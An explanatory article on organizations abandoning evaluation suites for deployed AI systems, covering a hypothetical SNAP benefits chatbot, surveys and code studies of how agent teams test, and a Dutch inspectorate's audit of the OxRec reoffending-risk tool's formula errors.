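# Why organizations abandon AI evaluation suites during deployment

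## What is an evaluation suite, and when should it be run again?

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases, with graders and pass marks, that an organization uses to judge whether an AI system does its job. Engineers usually call the tests "evals". Companies and public bodies build suites for systems based on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these systems can answer the same question differently each time and nobody can predict the answer from the code alone. A result applies to the day of the test, since the system, the facts it reports and the people who use it all change afterward. Some organizations run the suite again, while others cut the work short, let the suite go out of date, or stop running it while the system stays in use, all of which count as abandoning the evaluation. The more common this is, the less anyone knows about whether systems in use still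 work as they did in testing.

### A benefits office with 200 test cases

Take an invented benefits office somewhere in the 48 contiguous US states. It handles claims under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which gives low-income households money for food. An assistant on its website answers claimants' questions. The office rents the language model from a vendor and sends each question to it over the internet. Around the model, the office's developers have put a prompt (standing instructions that accompany every question), a document search that finds relevant pages of the office's guidance and passes them to the model, and a chat window. Before the launch in spring 2026, staff wrote 200 test cases, 40 of them about payments. One of the 40 looks like this:

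| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "We are a family of four. What is the most we can get each month?" |
| Grader | A rule in code: pass if the answer contains "$994", otherwise fail |
| Baseline | The launch version passed |
| Pass mark for the suite | At least 180 of the 200 cases, and at least 36 of the 40 on payments |

The office is invented, but $994 is the actual maximum monthly benefit for a household of four from October 2025 to September 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture's table *SNAP Fiscal Year 2026 Maximum Allotments and Deductions*. In *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, Propel, a company developing a SNAP assistant, describes a real test of the same form that asks for the maximum benefit for a single person and checks that the answer includes "$292".

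The grader is the rule, person or model that decides whether an answer passes. A rule in code costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it is crude. The one above would fail "994 dollars" and pass "the limit is no longer $994". A second language model can grade qualities that no such rule can capture. Propel used one to judge whether answers were in plain enough language for claimants. Human graders are the most trusted and the slowest. Grading mistakes can outweigh everything else that affects a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the company's own work. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After these faults were fixed and the program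 around the model was made less restrictive, the same model scored 95%.

The baseline is the recorded result of an earlier version. For the office, it is the list of all 200 passes and fails (184 passes at launch, 38 of them on payments), because a total alone would not show which answers had changed. The separate count for payments follows a suggestion in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, an FAQ for engineers, to report one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for faults the team can tolerate. If the office forbids any change that scores below either count, it has a release gate. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that without such a rule, even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice.

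Rerunning the same cases after a change is called regression testing. Anthropic says its purpose is to answer the question "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?" A case that the old version passed and the new version fails is called a negative flip.

### Model tests, product tests and program evaluations

The benchmark scores that vendors publish when they release a model are weak evidence about how a buyer's own product will perform. Benchmarks compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, while a product test covers everything the user interacts with, including the model, the prompt, the search and the surrounding code. hamel.dev gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its tests might check whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on graduate-level science questions is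 little evidence that the agent will do either.

Propel encountered this difference in practice and planned two suites on a common foundation. In February 2025, it found that most of the models it tried gave the previous fiscal year's income limits. As a benchmark result, that is a defect in the models, but it mattered much less for Propel's own product because the company could supply the current limits with each question. Refusing a risky question can be acceptable in a general benchmark, but Propel wanted to penalize refusals heavily in its product, since a claimant who gets no answer may then wait an hour on hold to speak to the agency.

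Zhou divides such a product into three layers: the guardrails that restrict what goes in and out, the components that assemble prompts and retrieve documents, and the wider application with its interface and logs. A fault in any of them can give the claimant a wrong or misleading answer even when the model works correctly. Official vocabulary makes these faults easy to miss. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), a framework for British public bodies, uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model layer. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a British government blog post, makes the same distinction and says that teams need both. A department that reports an "evaluation" in this sense may have examined only the model.

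Governments also use "evaluation" in an older sense. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on the subject, defines it as a systematic assessment of the design, implementation and outcomes of an intervention, meaning a policy, program or other activity intended to change something. In the United States, the Evidence Act likewise ties the term to the effectiveness and efficiency of programs, policies and organizations, according to the Department of Labor. An evaluation in this sense assesses whether the assistant was worth having, but may not establish whether it gets the payment rates right.

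The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* expressly excludes the technical assessment of AI systems. One of its hypothetical cases is similar to the benefits office. A department replaces a rule-based chatbot with one built on a language model, and evaluators measure whether users are more satisfied and whether fewer of them phone the call center. Both measures improve. Checking the accuracy of the answers is a separate task. "Baseline" here means the service before the AI was introduced, not an earlier version's test results. The two kinds of evaluation can produce conflicting results, because claimants may be happy with a quick, clear answer that is wrong and not call about it until their payment fails to arrive.

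### What makes an old result expire

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, documents and users that was tested. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* recommends running the tests after every significant change and at regular intervals after launch. Zhou proposes a frozen suite of high-value cases that runs automatically whenever the model, its provider, the prompt template or the search ranking changes, or the documents get a major update. The suite should also be run again when the users change.

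The office's developers adjusted their prompt until the old model gave good answers. A new model can respond differently to the same prompt, improving on most questions but failing some that the old model answered well. Replacing the model is called a model swap, whether the vendor or the office decides on it. Zhou points out that a product's behavior can change this way with no visible change to its own code, so an office that tests only when its developers release something will miss it. In a silent update, the vendor changes the model's behavior without a new version name or notice, so the office has no event to react to.

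Small changes to a prompt's wording can change the output a lot, as MIT Sloan Management Review notes. Suppose the office adds an instruction to answer in two sentences, to help people reading on phones. The answer about the maximum payment is still complete, but the answer about whether students can claim now leaves out the exceptions.

**The document search** supplies the passages the model works from. If a developer changes the ranking to put longer pages first, the short payment table may drop out of the results. The model then falls back on its training data and can easily give last year's payment rate, as Propel saw with income limits.

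**The documents.** SNAP amounts change every October. USDA told state agencies in *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum of August 21, that the maximum for a family of four would be $1,023 from October 1, 2026. If the suite is run in November with a grader that still expects $994, the assistant fails this case when the benefits office has loaded the new table and passes when the office has forgotten to. Propel's test has the same weakness, because the one-person maximum of $292 had already risen to $298 by October 2025.

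A suite is a sample of the questions that people ask, so it can become outdated when the users change. Suppose a factory closes and thousands of people who have never claimed before arrive at the website. The 200 old results may all still hold, but they cover a shrinking share of the traffic. MIT Sloan Management Review says to expect real questions to be much more varied than the ones developers make up, and advises teams to read the logs and add what they find to the suite. hamel.dev suggests reading at least 100 new conversations in each review cycle, and reports that cycles typically last two to four weeks.

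When the model, prompt or search changes, the office therefore needs to run the same cases again, because results can be compared with the baseline only if the cases are unchanged. When there are new documents or users, it needs to revise the cases first. Old and new scores may then no longer be directly comparable, and hamel.dev treats this as normal. If the earlier version of the system is still available, the office can run it on the revised cases too and record a new baseline.

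Tests should also be run on a schedule, because some changes come without announcement. *Evaluate*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, warns that a system that learns during use will change its behavior even when the deployed version stays the same. It asks for more rigorous monitoring of such systems after launch, and for more robust regression testing of AI than of ordinary software, because a small change in test data or parameters can matter more. Live monitoring, which measures behavior in real use, catches things that no prepared case anticipates, but Anthropic notes that problems reach users before the team knows about them. Live monitoring also usually lacks a reference answer to grade against.

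Anthropic recommends moving cases that a system has learned to pass into a regression suite that runs continuously and should score close to 100%. hamel.dev takes a constant pass as a sign that a test has become less useful, and would run it less often or retire it, starting with the expensive ones. The two recommendations mostly agree once cost and stakes are considered. In hamel.dev's examples, a cheap check in code can run on every change even if it always passes. An expensive model-graded check of medium importance that always passes can run every two weeks or be retired, but an equally expensive check for leaks of confidential information runs before each release. By this reasoning, the benefits office has no good reason to skip its payment checks, which cost almost nothing. All of this advice comes from experience rather than measurement. hamel.dev labels its answers "sharp opinions",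 and Zhou drew on existing literature and on work with one clinical research platform.

### Five reasons for a missing result

If someone asks the benefits office whether its assistant still works and gets no convincing test result, there are at least five possible explanations. The dates in the office's records are the best way to tell which one is correct.

| Situation | In the benefits office | What the records show | Abandoned evaluation? |
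|---|---|---|---|
| Suite never built | Staff try a dozen questions by hand and launch | No plan, no cases, no baseline | No |
| Plan cut before completion | The plan calls for 200 cases; staff write 70 and then stop | A plan, and fewer cases than it calls for | Yes |
| Suite left to go stale | The tests run every night, still with "$994" in November 2026 | Recent runs of old cases | Yes |
| Sound suite not rerun after a change | The cases are up to date; the vendor swaps the model and nobody runs them | A last run older than the last change | Yes |
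| System retired | The office switches the assistant off and stops testing it | A shutdown no later than the end of testing | No |

Outsiders cannot tell an organization that never built an evaluation suite from one that planned a suite and then cut it. Only a document from before the launch can show that more testing was intended. If none has been found, it is safest to say only that testing was weak or missing.

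A stale suite may produce a reassuring result every morning, but running it more often won't fix it, because someone has to rewrite the test cases. Anthropic says that a suite needs "ongoing attention and clear ownership" to remain useful. If a suite has simply not been run, running it is enough, at least at first. After a year without use it will be stale as well, so an organization can develop the second problem without anyone deciding anything.

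Dropping individual cases counts as maintaining the suite rather than abandoning it, provided that somebody chose to drop them and the remaining cases still cover what claimants ask. For example, the office might delete the six questions about a scheme it has closed, or retire a costly check that has passed for months.

An organization can properly stop running its evaluation suite when it retires the whole system. Boban lists retirement as the final step of the life cycle and warns against leaving forgotten models running. If the benefits office takes the chat window off its website and stops the tests, but its telephone staff still use the same assistant to look up answers for callers, the office has abandoned the evaluation of a system that is still in use.

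## How many deployed AI systems are tested repeatedly?

Most of the available figures concern AI agents rather than simpler assistants. In an agent, a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a database. In a survey of 1,340 people at the end of 2025, about half said they test their agents on prepared cases, but the published results do not show how many run the tests again after a change. The surveys mostly establish whether a team tests at all. To count abandoned evaluations, researchers would also need to know when each system last changed and when its team last ran the tests.

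### Teams with agents already in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how teams check agents that already have users. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 responses to an online survey, all collected between April and November 2025. One of its main findings is that 75% of the interviewed teams do without formal benchmarks. Another is that 74% of teams depend mainly on human evaluation, though this figure is based on only 31 of the survey responses.

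The researchers recruited interviewees first from teams they knew at major technology companies, then through contacts and industry events. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in full production and six were in pilots with real users. Fifteen teams belonged to large or well-established organizations and five to start-ups.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The benefits office's 200 cases are roughly such a set, with a pass mark added. Of the other five teams, one built its benchmark from scratch, with experts supplying the correct answers, and four assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets. These five teams could rerun their benchmarks, but Pan and colleagues do not report how often they did.

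The teams without a benchmark looked for problems through user feedback, monitoring of live use, and A/B tests, in which some users get one version and others get another. An A/B test can catch some regressions, but the two groups of users ask different questions, so it doesn't show how both versions answer the same one. If a new version of the benefits assistant explained the rules better but got more payment amounts wrong, average satisfaction could rise while the negative flips (answers that went from right to wrong) went unnoticed.

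Some teams explained why they had no benchmark or struggled to build one. Two needed months to collect and label data because no public data existed in their fields. Another found a standard set of cases impractical because its clients' tools and ways of speaking differed so much.

The 74% figure needs care because few people answered the question behind it. All the survey questions were optional, and only 111 people stated what stage their system had reached. Pan and colleagues kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. The evaluation question was in an additional section that people could decline, and only 31 of the 86 answered it. In its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Measuring Agents in Production* reports a survey of 86 deployed systems instead of 306 practitioners, which is closer to the 31 answers behind the figure but still far higher.

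Each of those 31 people ticked all the methods "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in the system's output. Twenty-three (74%) ticked at least one kind of human check, such as expert review or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Sixteen (52%) used a model to check the output, and 13 (42%) used rules. Human checks were the most common, but because people could tick more than one method, the answers don't show that teams depended "primarily" on human checks, as the abstract claims.

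The list of methods also had no option for rerunning the same cases after a change. A team could tick "expert review" whether its experts graded 200 fixed answers before every release or its staff looked over each answer before sending it. In the interviews, human checking often meant approving the agent's work as it came in. For example, one team's engineers decide whether to carry out their agent's recommendations. If a benefits worker checked every answer before sending it, claimants would see fewer mistakes, but the office would know whether its new model was worse than the old one only if someone recorded the verdicts and compared them on similar questions.

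The 31 respondents were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. For the 15 of 20 interviewed teams without a benchmark, it would run from about 53% to 89%. It is reasonable to conclude from the study that human checks are common and formal test sets are not, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

### A vendor's survey of 1,340 people

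LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a much larger sample and a more relevant question. The company collected 1,340 responses between November 18 and December 2, 2025. This is a vendor survey. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for monitoring and evaluating them, which the report invites readers to try at the end.

Of the respondents, 52.4% reported "offline" evaluation, which means running the agent on a prepared test set, and 37.3% reported "online" evaluation, which means grading its behavior in real use. Another 29.5% did not evaluate at all, though many of them had no agents in use yet. Among the 57.3% of respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation and 44.8% did online evaluation.

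LangChain takes the 52.4% as a sign that many teams see the importance of catching regressions before deployment. The figure would include teams that test once before launch as well as teams that test every night, so it is best read as the maximum share of respondents who rerun a prepared test set. The 22.8% also combines different groups, since it counts teams that never had a suite together with any that built one and dropped it.

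The survey also found that 89% of respondents had some form of observability, meaning that they record what the agent does so that they can inspect it later. Far fewer judge whether the agent's actions were right. If the benefits office stores every answer about payment amounts but nobody compares them with the current table, it has the data it needs for live monitoring but isn't measuring accuracy.

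The two surveys agree fairly well where they overlap. LangChain reports that 53.3% used a language model as a grader, close to the 52% of Pan and colleagues' respondents who used model-based checks. Human review was less common in LangChain's sample, at 59.8% against 74%. Teams also seem to be partway through setting up regular tests. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 practitioners, 11 of whom described moving from improvised checks to reusable ones. Most had not finished.

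### What open-source code shows

Three groups have examined the tests in open-source agents, where researchers can read the code instead of relying on people's own accounts.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, in 439 agent applications and 39 frameworks for building agents. More than 70% of the testing effort went into parts that behave predictably, such as tools and fixed workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans what to do, and about 1% of the tests involved prompts. Hasan and colleagues recommend that developers adopt regression tests for prompts.

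In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 agent projects as they stood in May 2026, each with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found conventional software tests in 137 projects (87%) and tests related to security or safety in 95 (61%). Only 78 (50%) had files for evaluations, benchmarks or deliberate attacks on the system. Just eight had tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a document tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions.

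Dai and colleagues' 50% is a share of projects, while Hasan and colleagues' 1% is the share of tests that involve prompts. A project with 1,000 unit tests and one folder of evaluation cases would support both findings. The 50% also covers more than evaluation suites, since it includes code for running public benchmarks and scenarios for attacking the agent. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, has one of the sets of evaluations closest to a regression suite. They check whether the model chooses the expected sequence of tools, as well as whether the surrounding code works.

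Agents that have tests can still leave much of their code untested. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, ran the existing tests of ten large open-source agents. The tests executed 49% of all lines on average, and 44% of the code that depends on the model's output, such as code that decides which tool to use next.

The researchers then planted artificial faults in this model-dependent code. On average, the tests caught only 34% of them, ranging from 4% for RD-Agent, an agent for data-driven research, to 71% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result partly to reusable tools that let its developers simulate many realistic situations.

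Xiong and colleagues built a tool to write additional tests and used it to find 88 previously unknown bugs in the ten agents. Developers had confirmed 69 of them when the paper was submitted. One of the bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its code was supposed to remove passwords and similar secrets before saving a record of the agent's actions, but it missed secrets stored in a list inside another list.

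Even a perfect score on these measures would be weak evidence that the agent answers well. All ten projects rely heavily on fake model responses in their tests. This keeps the tests cheap and consistent, but a test that never calls the real model gives the same result whichever model is installed. After a model swap, every such test could pass even if the agent gave users worse answers.

A code repository can show which tests the developers wrote, and researchers can run them to measure what they cover. It usually can't show what happens after an organization installs the software, connects its own model and adds its own prompt and documents. Dai and colleagues warn that they may have missed hosted services and deployment-specific settings, and that they counted visible practices without measuring how well those practices work. A folder of evaluation cases doesn't show whether anyone has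 used them, or how recently.

Public code can also omit tests that a company keeps private. A company may publish its code but keep its evaluation cases in a spreadsheet or on an internal system, especially if they contain customers' questions. Many agents have no public code. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 20 teams had written their own agent software instead of using an outside framework, so the tests in public frameworks are weak evidence about those teams' tests.

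### Why there is no rate of abandonment

The abandonment rate is the share of evaluation suites that teams stop using or updating over a given period while the AI system is still in use. A one-time survey cannot measure this rate, and neither can repeated surveys of different people.

Two surveys a year apart can both show that 52% of deployed systems have a suite that the team runs regularly, even if many teams have abandoned theirs in between. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems that all stay in use, each survey would count 520 with a suite. If they are the same 520, no team has abandoned its suite. If 200 teams have stopped and 200 others have started, teams have abandoned 38% of the original suites in a year.

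LangChain's yearly survey found that 57% of respondents had agents in production in 2025, compared with 51% in its previous survey, *State of AI Agents*. The comparison gives some idea of how adoption is growing, but the surveys drew separate samples and did not follow the same systems.

A few sources contain data over time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) covers one language model application through 38 test runs in four weeks of releases. Four weeks is too short to tell whether a team will keep testing, particularly when the tests are the subject of the research. Similar records for hundreds of systems over several years would make it possible to calculate a rate of repeated testing.

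Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, based its *State of AI Engineering* report on data that more than a thousand customers' AI applications send to it automatically. More than 70% of these organizations used at least three models, and 22% still used the older GPT-4o in March 2026. Such data could help to date a model swap, but Datadog did not count how many customers reran their tests afterward.

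| Source | What the researchers examined | Closest result to repeat testing | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | 20 teams with agents in production or pilots | 5 had a benchmark | How often they reran it |
| Pan and colleagues, survey | 31 people with agents in production or pilots | 23 used human checks | Whether they checked the same cases again |
| LangChain | 1,340 people, 57% with agents in production | 52% used a prepared test set | When they last ran it |
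| Hasan and colleagues | Unit tests in 39 frameworks and 439 applications | About 1% of tests involved prompts | Testing outside the public code |
| Dai and colleagues | 157 open-source projects | 78 had evaluation files or similar | Whether anyone ran them |
| Xiong and colleagues | Existing tests of 10 large agents | Tests executed 49% of lines on average | Quality of answers from a real model |
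| Datadog | Data from over 1,000 customers | 22% still used GPT-4o in March 2026 | Any testing |

A study of abandonment would have to start with a list of systems at launch and the testing each team had planned, or it would miss plans that teams cut before finishing. It would then record every change to the model, prompt, search and documents, every test run, and every revision of the test cases until each system was retired, though it would still miss unannounced updates.

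Part of this record already exists for open-source projects. GitHub keeps the history of edits, so researchers could check whether developers kept updating their evaluation cases as they changed the prompts. Some projects also keep logs of automatic test runs. However, Dai and colleagues studied a single snapshot of each project, and Xiong and colleagues studied a single version of each agent.

Researchers could also ask teams whether they have stopped using tests they built, and why. Pan and colleagues' interview outline includes a question about whether and why a team had abandoned a prototype, but no equivalent question about tests.

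### Which way the samples lean

Most of the likely biases in the two surveys make testing look more common than it is. Pan and colleagues advertised theirs at an agent conference and a meetup, through an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. People who follow such events probably know more about good testing practice than the average developer. The researchers describe their study as documenting "the leading edge" of practice and acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents their own professional networks.

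Pan and colleagues also asked people who had worked on several agents to answer about only one, and suggested choosing the one they knew best or the most developed one. Someone who maintains a flagship product and an old internal chatbot would probably choose the flagship. If nobody has tested the chatbot since its launch, the survey would miss the kind of system whose testing is most likely to be abandoned.

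LangChain's respondents probably include many users of its own products, who are more likely than other developers to know about evaluation tools. Technology companies employed 63% of the respondents, and government is not among the six largest industries LangChain lists, so the results may not apply to a benefits office. People in both surveys described their own work, and some may have reported testing they planned but had not done. Teams that had stopped testing would also have little reason to volunteer for a survey about it.

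Other features of the research make testing look rarer than it is. LangChain's overall figures include people who had not yet deployed anything, who were less likely to evaluate. Pan and colleagues don't count A/B tests and other useful checks as benchmarks. The repository studies miss private suites, but their samples also leave out many of the projects likely to have the weakest tests. Dai and colleagues included only projects with some following, and Xiong and colleagues required at least 10,000 stars, a recent release and a test suite they could run. The ten agents in Xiong and colleagues' study are therefore probably better tested than most, even though their existing tests missed about two-thirds of the planted faults.

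## What have audits found about public systems that were not tested again?

Audits can reach systems that surveys miss, because the auditor chooses the system and the owner doesn't have to volunteer. The auditor can also often read the code and test records instead of relying on the owner's account. Auditors tend to pick systems that already worry them, so their findings can't show how often organizations abandon evaluations. But they can show how a fault survives when nobody looks for it. The best-documented example is a Dutch tool that produced wrong numbers for about seven years.

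### OxRec, a formula with one validation

The three Dutch probation organizations advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people, including how likely they are to reoffend. Since 2018, their staff have had to fill in OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) whenever they prepare this advice. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool between January and October 2025 and concluded in its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), that the probation organizations had never applied OxRec correctly.

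OxRec is much simpler than a chatbot. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, using Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. The Dutch version uses about 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, work, income and drug use. Each has a weight, and the software adds up the weights and uses a formula to turn the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high. The same inputs always give the same result, and the weights and formulas are public, so OxRec is among the easiest deployed systems to test.

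The Inspectorate considers OxRec to be AI, but the probation services argued that it is not, because it does not keep learning during use. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article in a Dutch law journal, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) point out that EU law does not require an AI system to keep learning. They find the Inspectorate's view defensible because OxRec's weights come from data, but have reservations because people decided in advance which characteristics would count and how they would combine. If the Inspectorate is right, most of the EU's requirements for high-risk AI will apply to OxRec from August 2030.

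The inspectors compared the probation services' software with the published formulas and found three errors. The version history showed that all three dated from the launch in 2018.

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The software applied each to the wrong group, which made prisoners look less likely to reoffend and other people more likely.

**A wrong cutoff.** The software treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they had not been in prison.

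For reoffending of any kind, the software gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the correct 0.571. In a Cox model, a weight of *w* multiplies the predicted rate of reoffending by e^*w*, so a drug problem raised that rate by 67% instead of 77%, all else being equal.

The first two errors canceled each other out for one group. The software mistook short-term prisoners for non-prisoners, then used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners, and so arrived at the right formula by accident. Anyone who repaired the swap alone would have introduced a new error:

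| Person | Formula the software should use | Formula it used from 2018 | Formula after a repair of the swap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in prison | Non-prisoner | Prisoner (wrong) | Non-prisoner (right) |
| In prison for less than six months | Prisoner | Prisoner (right) | Non-prisoner (wrong) |
| In prison for six months or more | Prisoner | Non-prisoner (wrong) | Prisoner (right) |

The middle row would be a negative flip, which a regression test with one short-term prisoner in it would catch.

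The software also left out two of the original characteristics. The services dropped migration background because using it would discriminate directly. Instead, every person receives 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which is the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. The other characteristic, severe mental illness such as psychosis, was missing from the Dutch validation data. The software therefore treats everyone as free of it, and people who have such an illness get a score that is too low. Probation officers had no way to enter the diagnosis.

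### How many risk assessments were wrong?

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the correct formulas and weights and once the way the probation services' software did.

| Result of the simulation | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
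| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

The percentage was never exactly right, though the error was sometimes too small to show after rounding. Many errors left the risk category unchanged. For example, a person whose risk should have been 37% but came out as 35% was rated medium either way. Predictions of violent reoffending were less affected because the two swapped formulas differ less for that type of crime.

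The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gave the public a higher figure, saying that the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". In the simulation, the risk category was wrong for 21% of possible combinations of answers for reoffending of any kind, and for 6% for violent reoffending. These are not shares of recommendations, because the simulation counts a rare profile as much as a common one. The share of wrong categories among the people whom the services assessed could be higher or lower.

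The same problem affects the direction of the errors. In the simulation, the software underestimated the risk of any reoffending for 75% of combinations. Three of the four possible answers to the question about time in prison are six months or longer. Each answer appeared equally often in the full list of combinations, so about three-quarters of the simulated people were longer-term prisoners, whose estimated risk the swap made too low. The probation services also assess suspects and convicted people who have not been in prison, whose estimated risk the swap made too high. If they make up most of the real caseload, overestimates may have been more common than underestimates.

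The probation services could probably find out how many people had received the wrong category by running their old answers through the correct formula. The Inspectorate notes that the services could have retrained OxRec on the data they had collected since 2018, which suggests that many of those answers still exist.

The errors' effect on sentences would be harder to determine. OxRec's result appears in the probation report, and the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention it, all concerning its prediction of general reoffending. Officers can depart from the result if they give reasons. Their final judgment matched it in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, but some of them would have reached the same conclusion without the tool.

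### Which checks were done, and why the errors lasted

Before the launch, the probation services asked OxRec's developers to validate the tool on Dutch data. The developers used records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012 and found that OxRec greatly overestimated how often Dutch people reoffended. It was also worse at telling reoffenders from non-reoffenders than it had been in Sweden. The usual measure of that ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

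The developers corrected the overestimate by scaling down everyone's predicted risk by the same factor. This corrected the average but left the Swedish weights unchanged. It could not improve the AUC, because scaling every score equally doesn't change their order. Differences in how 11 of the 13 characteristics are defined may have contributed to the weaker result. For example, employment in the original model meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also includes volunteering and looking after children.

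| Check | Before the launch | Between the launch and the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with actual reoffending | Yes, on 15,401 people | Not repeated, and no plan to repeat it |
| Compare the software's results with the published formula | Too few software tests to expose the errors | Not done well enough to expose them |
| Retrain the weights on Dutch data | No | No |
| Measure whether the neighborhood and income questions make the predictions better | No | No, despite public criticism in 2020 |

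The validation checked the model, but the worst errors were in the software that the probation services built around it. That software applied the formula to the wrong people, which a study of the published formula could not reveal. Similarly, if a buyer relies on a chatbot vendor's benchmarks, those benchmarks don't cover the software built around the chatbot.

A developer could probably have found the error by making up one long-term prisoner, working out the risk by hand from the published article and comparing it with the percentage on the screen. The choice of prisoner hardly mattered, because almost every combination of inputs gave a wrong percentage. The test takes minutes and needs no data on real offenders.

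Testing against real outcomes would have taken longer, but the services also had time for that. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years, so by 2020 or 2021 they could have checked whether the people they assessed in 2018 had reoffended. If prisoners had reoffended more than predicted and other people less, someone might have suspected that the formulas were wrong. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the advice can lead to treatment or supervision that changes people's behavior.

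*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* attributes the missing checks to the fact that no person or committee was responsible for using and maintaining the algorithms. Knowledge about the algorithms was scattered across the three organizations, staff gave advice about them case by case, and the three boards of directors made the decisions. The report contains no sign that anyone canceled a planned test or ran out of money for one.

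Everyday use was unlikely to expose the errors either. A result of 35% looks as believable as one of 40%, and the software did not show officers how much each answer had contributed. Officers often never learn whether the person went on to reoffend. Their training also discouraged doubt, with a staff podcast comparing an officer's own judgment to a coin toss. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that OxRec could sway their decision when they were unsure.

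In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighborhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighborhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation services replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister told parliament that the score reflected socioeconomic status. Neither explained why the neighborhood score could not stand in for ethnicity. The services added that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, which raises the question of why they kept it. Five years later, the Inspectorate found that the services had taken no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination. An investigation in 2020 might not have uncovered the swapped formulas, but it would have given someone a reason to examine the code.

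OxRec fits two of the five explanations for a missing test result. Nobody ever built an adequate test suite for its software. A sound test of its predictions did exist, but nobody ran it again, although the services had since put the model into new software and the Dutch data were getting old. Failing to repeat that test counts as abandoning an evaluation in the broad sense, but not in the narrower sense of dropping a suite built for repeated use, because as far as the records show, nobody had ever intended to run the validation twice.

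The probation services also use three tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. The tools add up whole points that the officer can see, and the inspectors found no errors in their software. However, the services had never validated any of them. Other researchers had tested STATIC-99R on Dutch men, with data from 1995 to 2002, and found an AUC of 0.74, but they did not check whether its risk categories matched actual rates of reoffending. The services had no Dutch validation for the other two tools. Because they never built an evaluation suite for any of the three, it is unknown how well the tools predict reoffending in the current Dutch caseload.

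### From the first warning to the pause

The Inspectorate told the boards of the probation organizations about its first findings in July 2025. The organizations stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have filled in the tool about 25,000 times between those dates.

In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Struijs, a member of parliament, asked why the pause had not come sooner. State Secretary Van Bruggen answered that the change affected the daily work of many officers, and that the services needed time to agree on new procedures so that the quality of their advice would not suffer. The Inspectorate had considered a temporary stop logical if the services couldn't fix the errors quickly, but acknowledged their similar warning that stopping would seriously disrupt their work. Undetected errors do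 more harm in a tool that staff must use for every piece of advice, because such a tool is hard to switch off.

The services repaired the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025, according to the justice ministry's reply to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The letter mentions "some adjustments" but specifies only this one. If the services left the six-month cutoff unchanged, they began applying the wrong formula to short-term prisoners that autumn, after seven years of applying the right one. The Inspectorate recommends that the services verify the software again after every change, which covers this risk.

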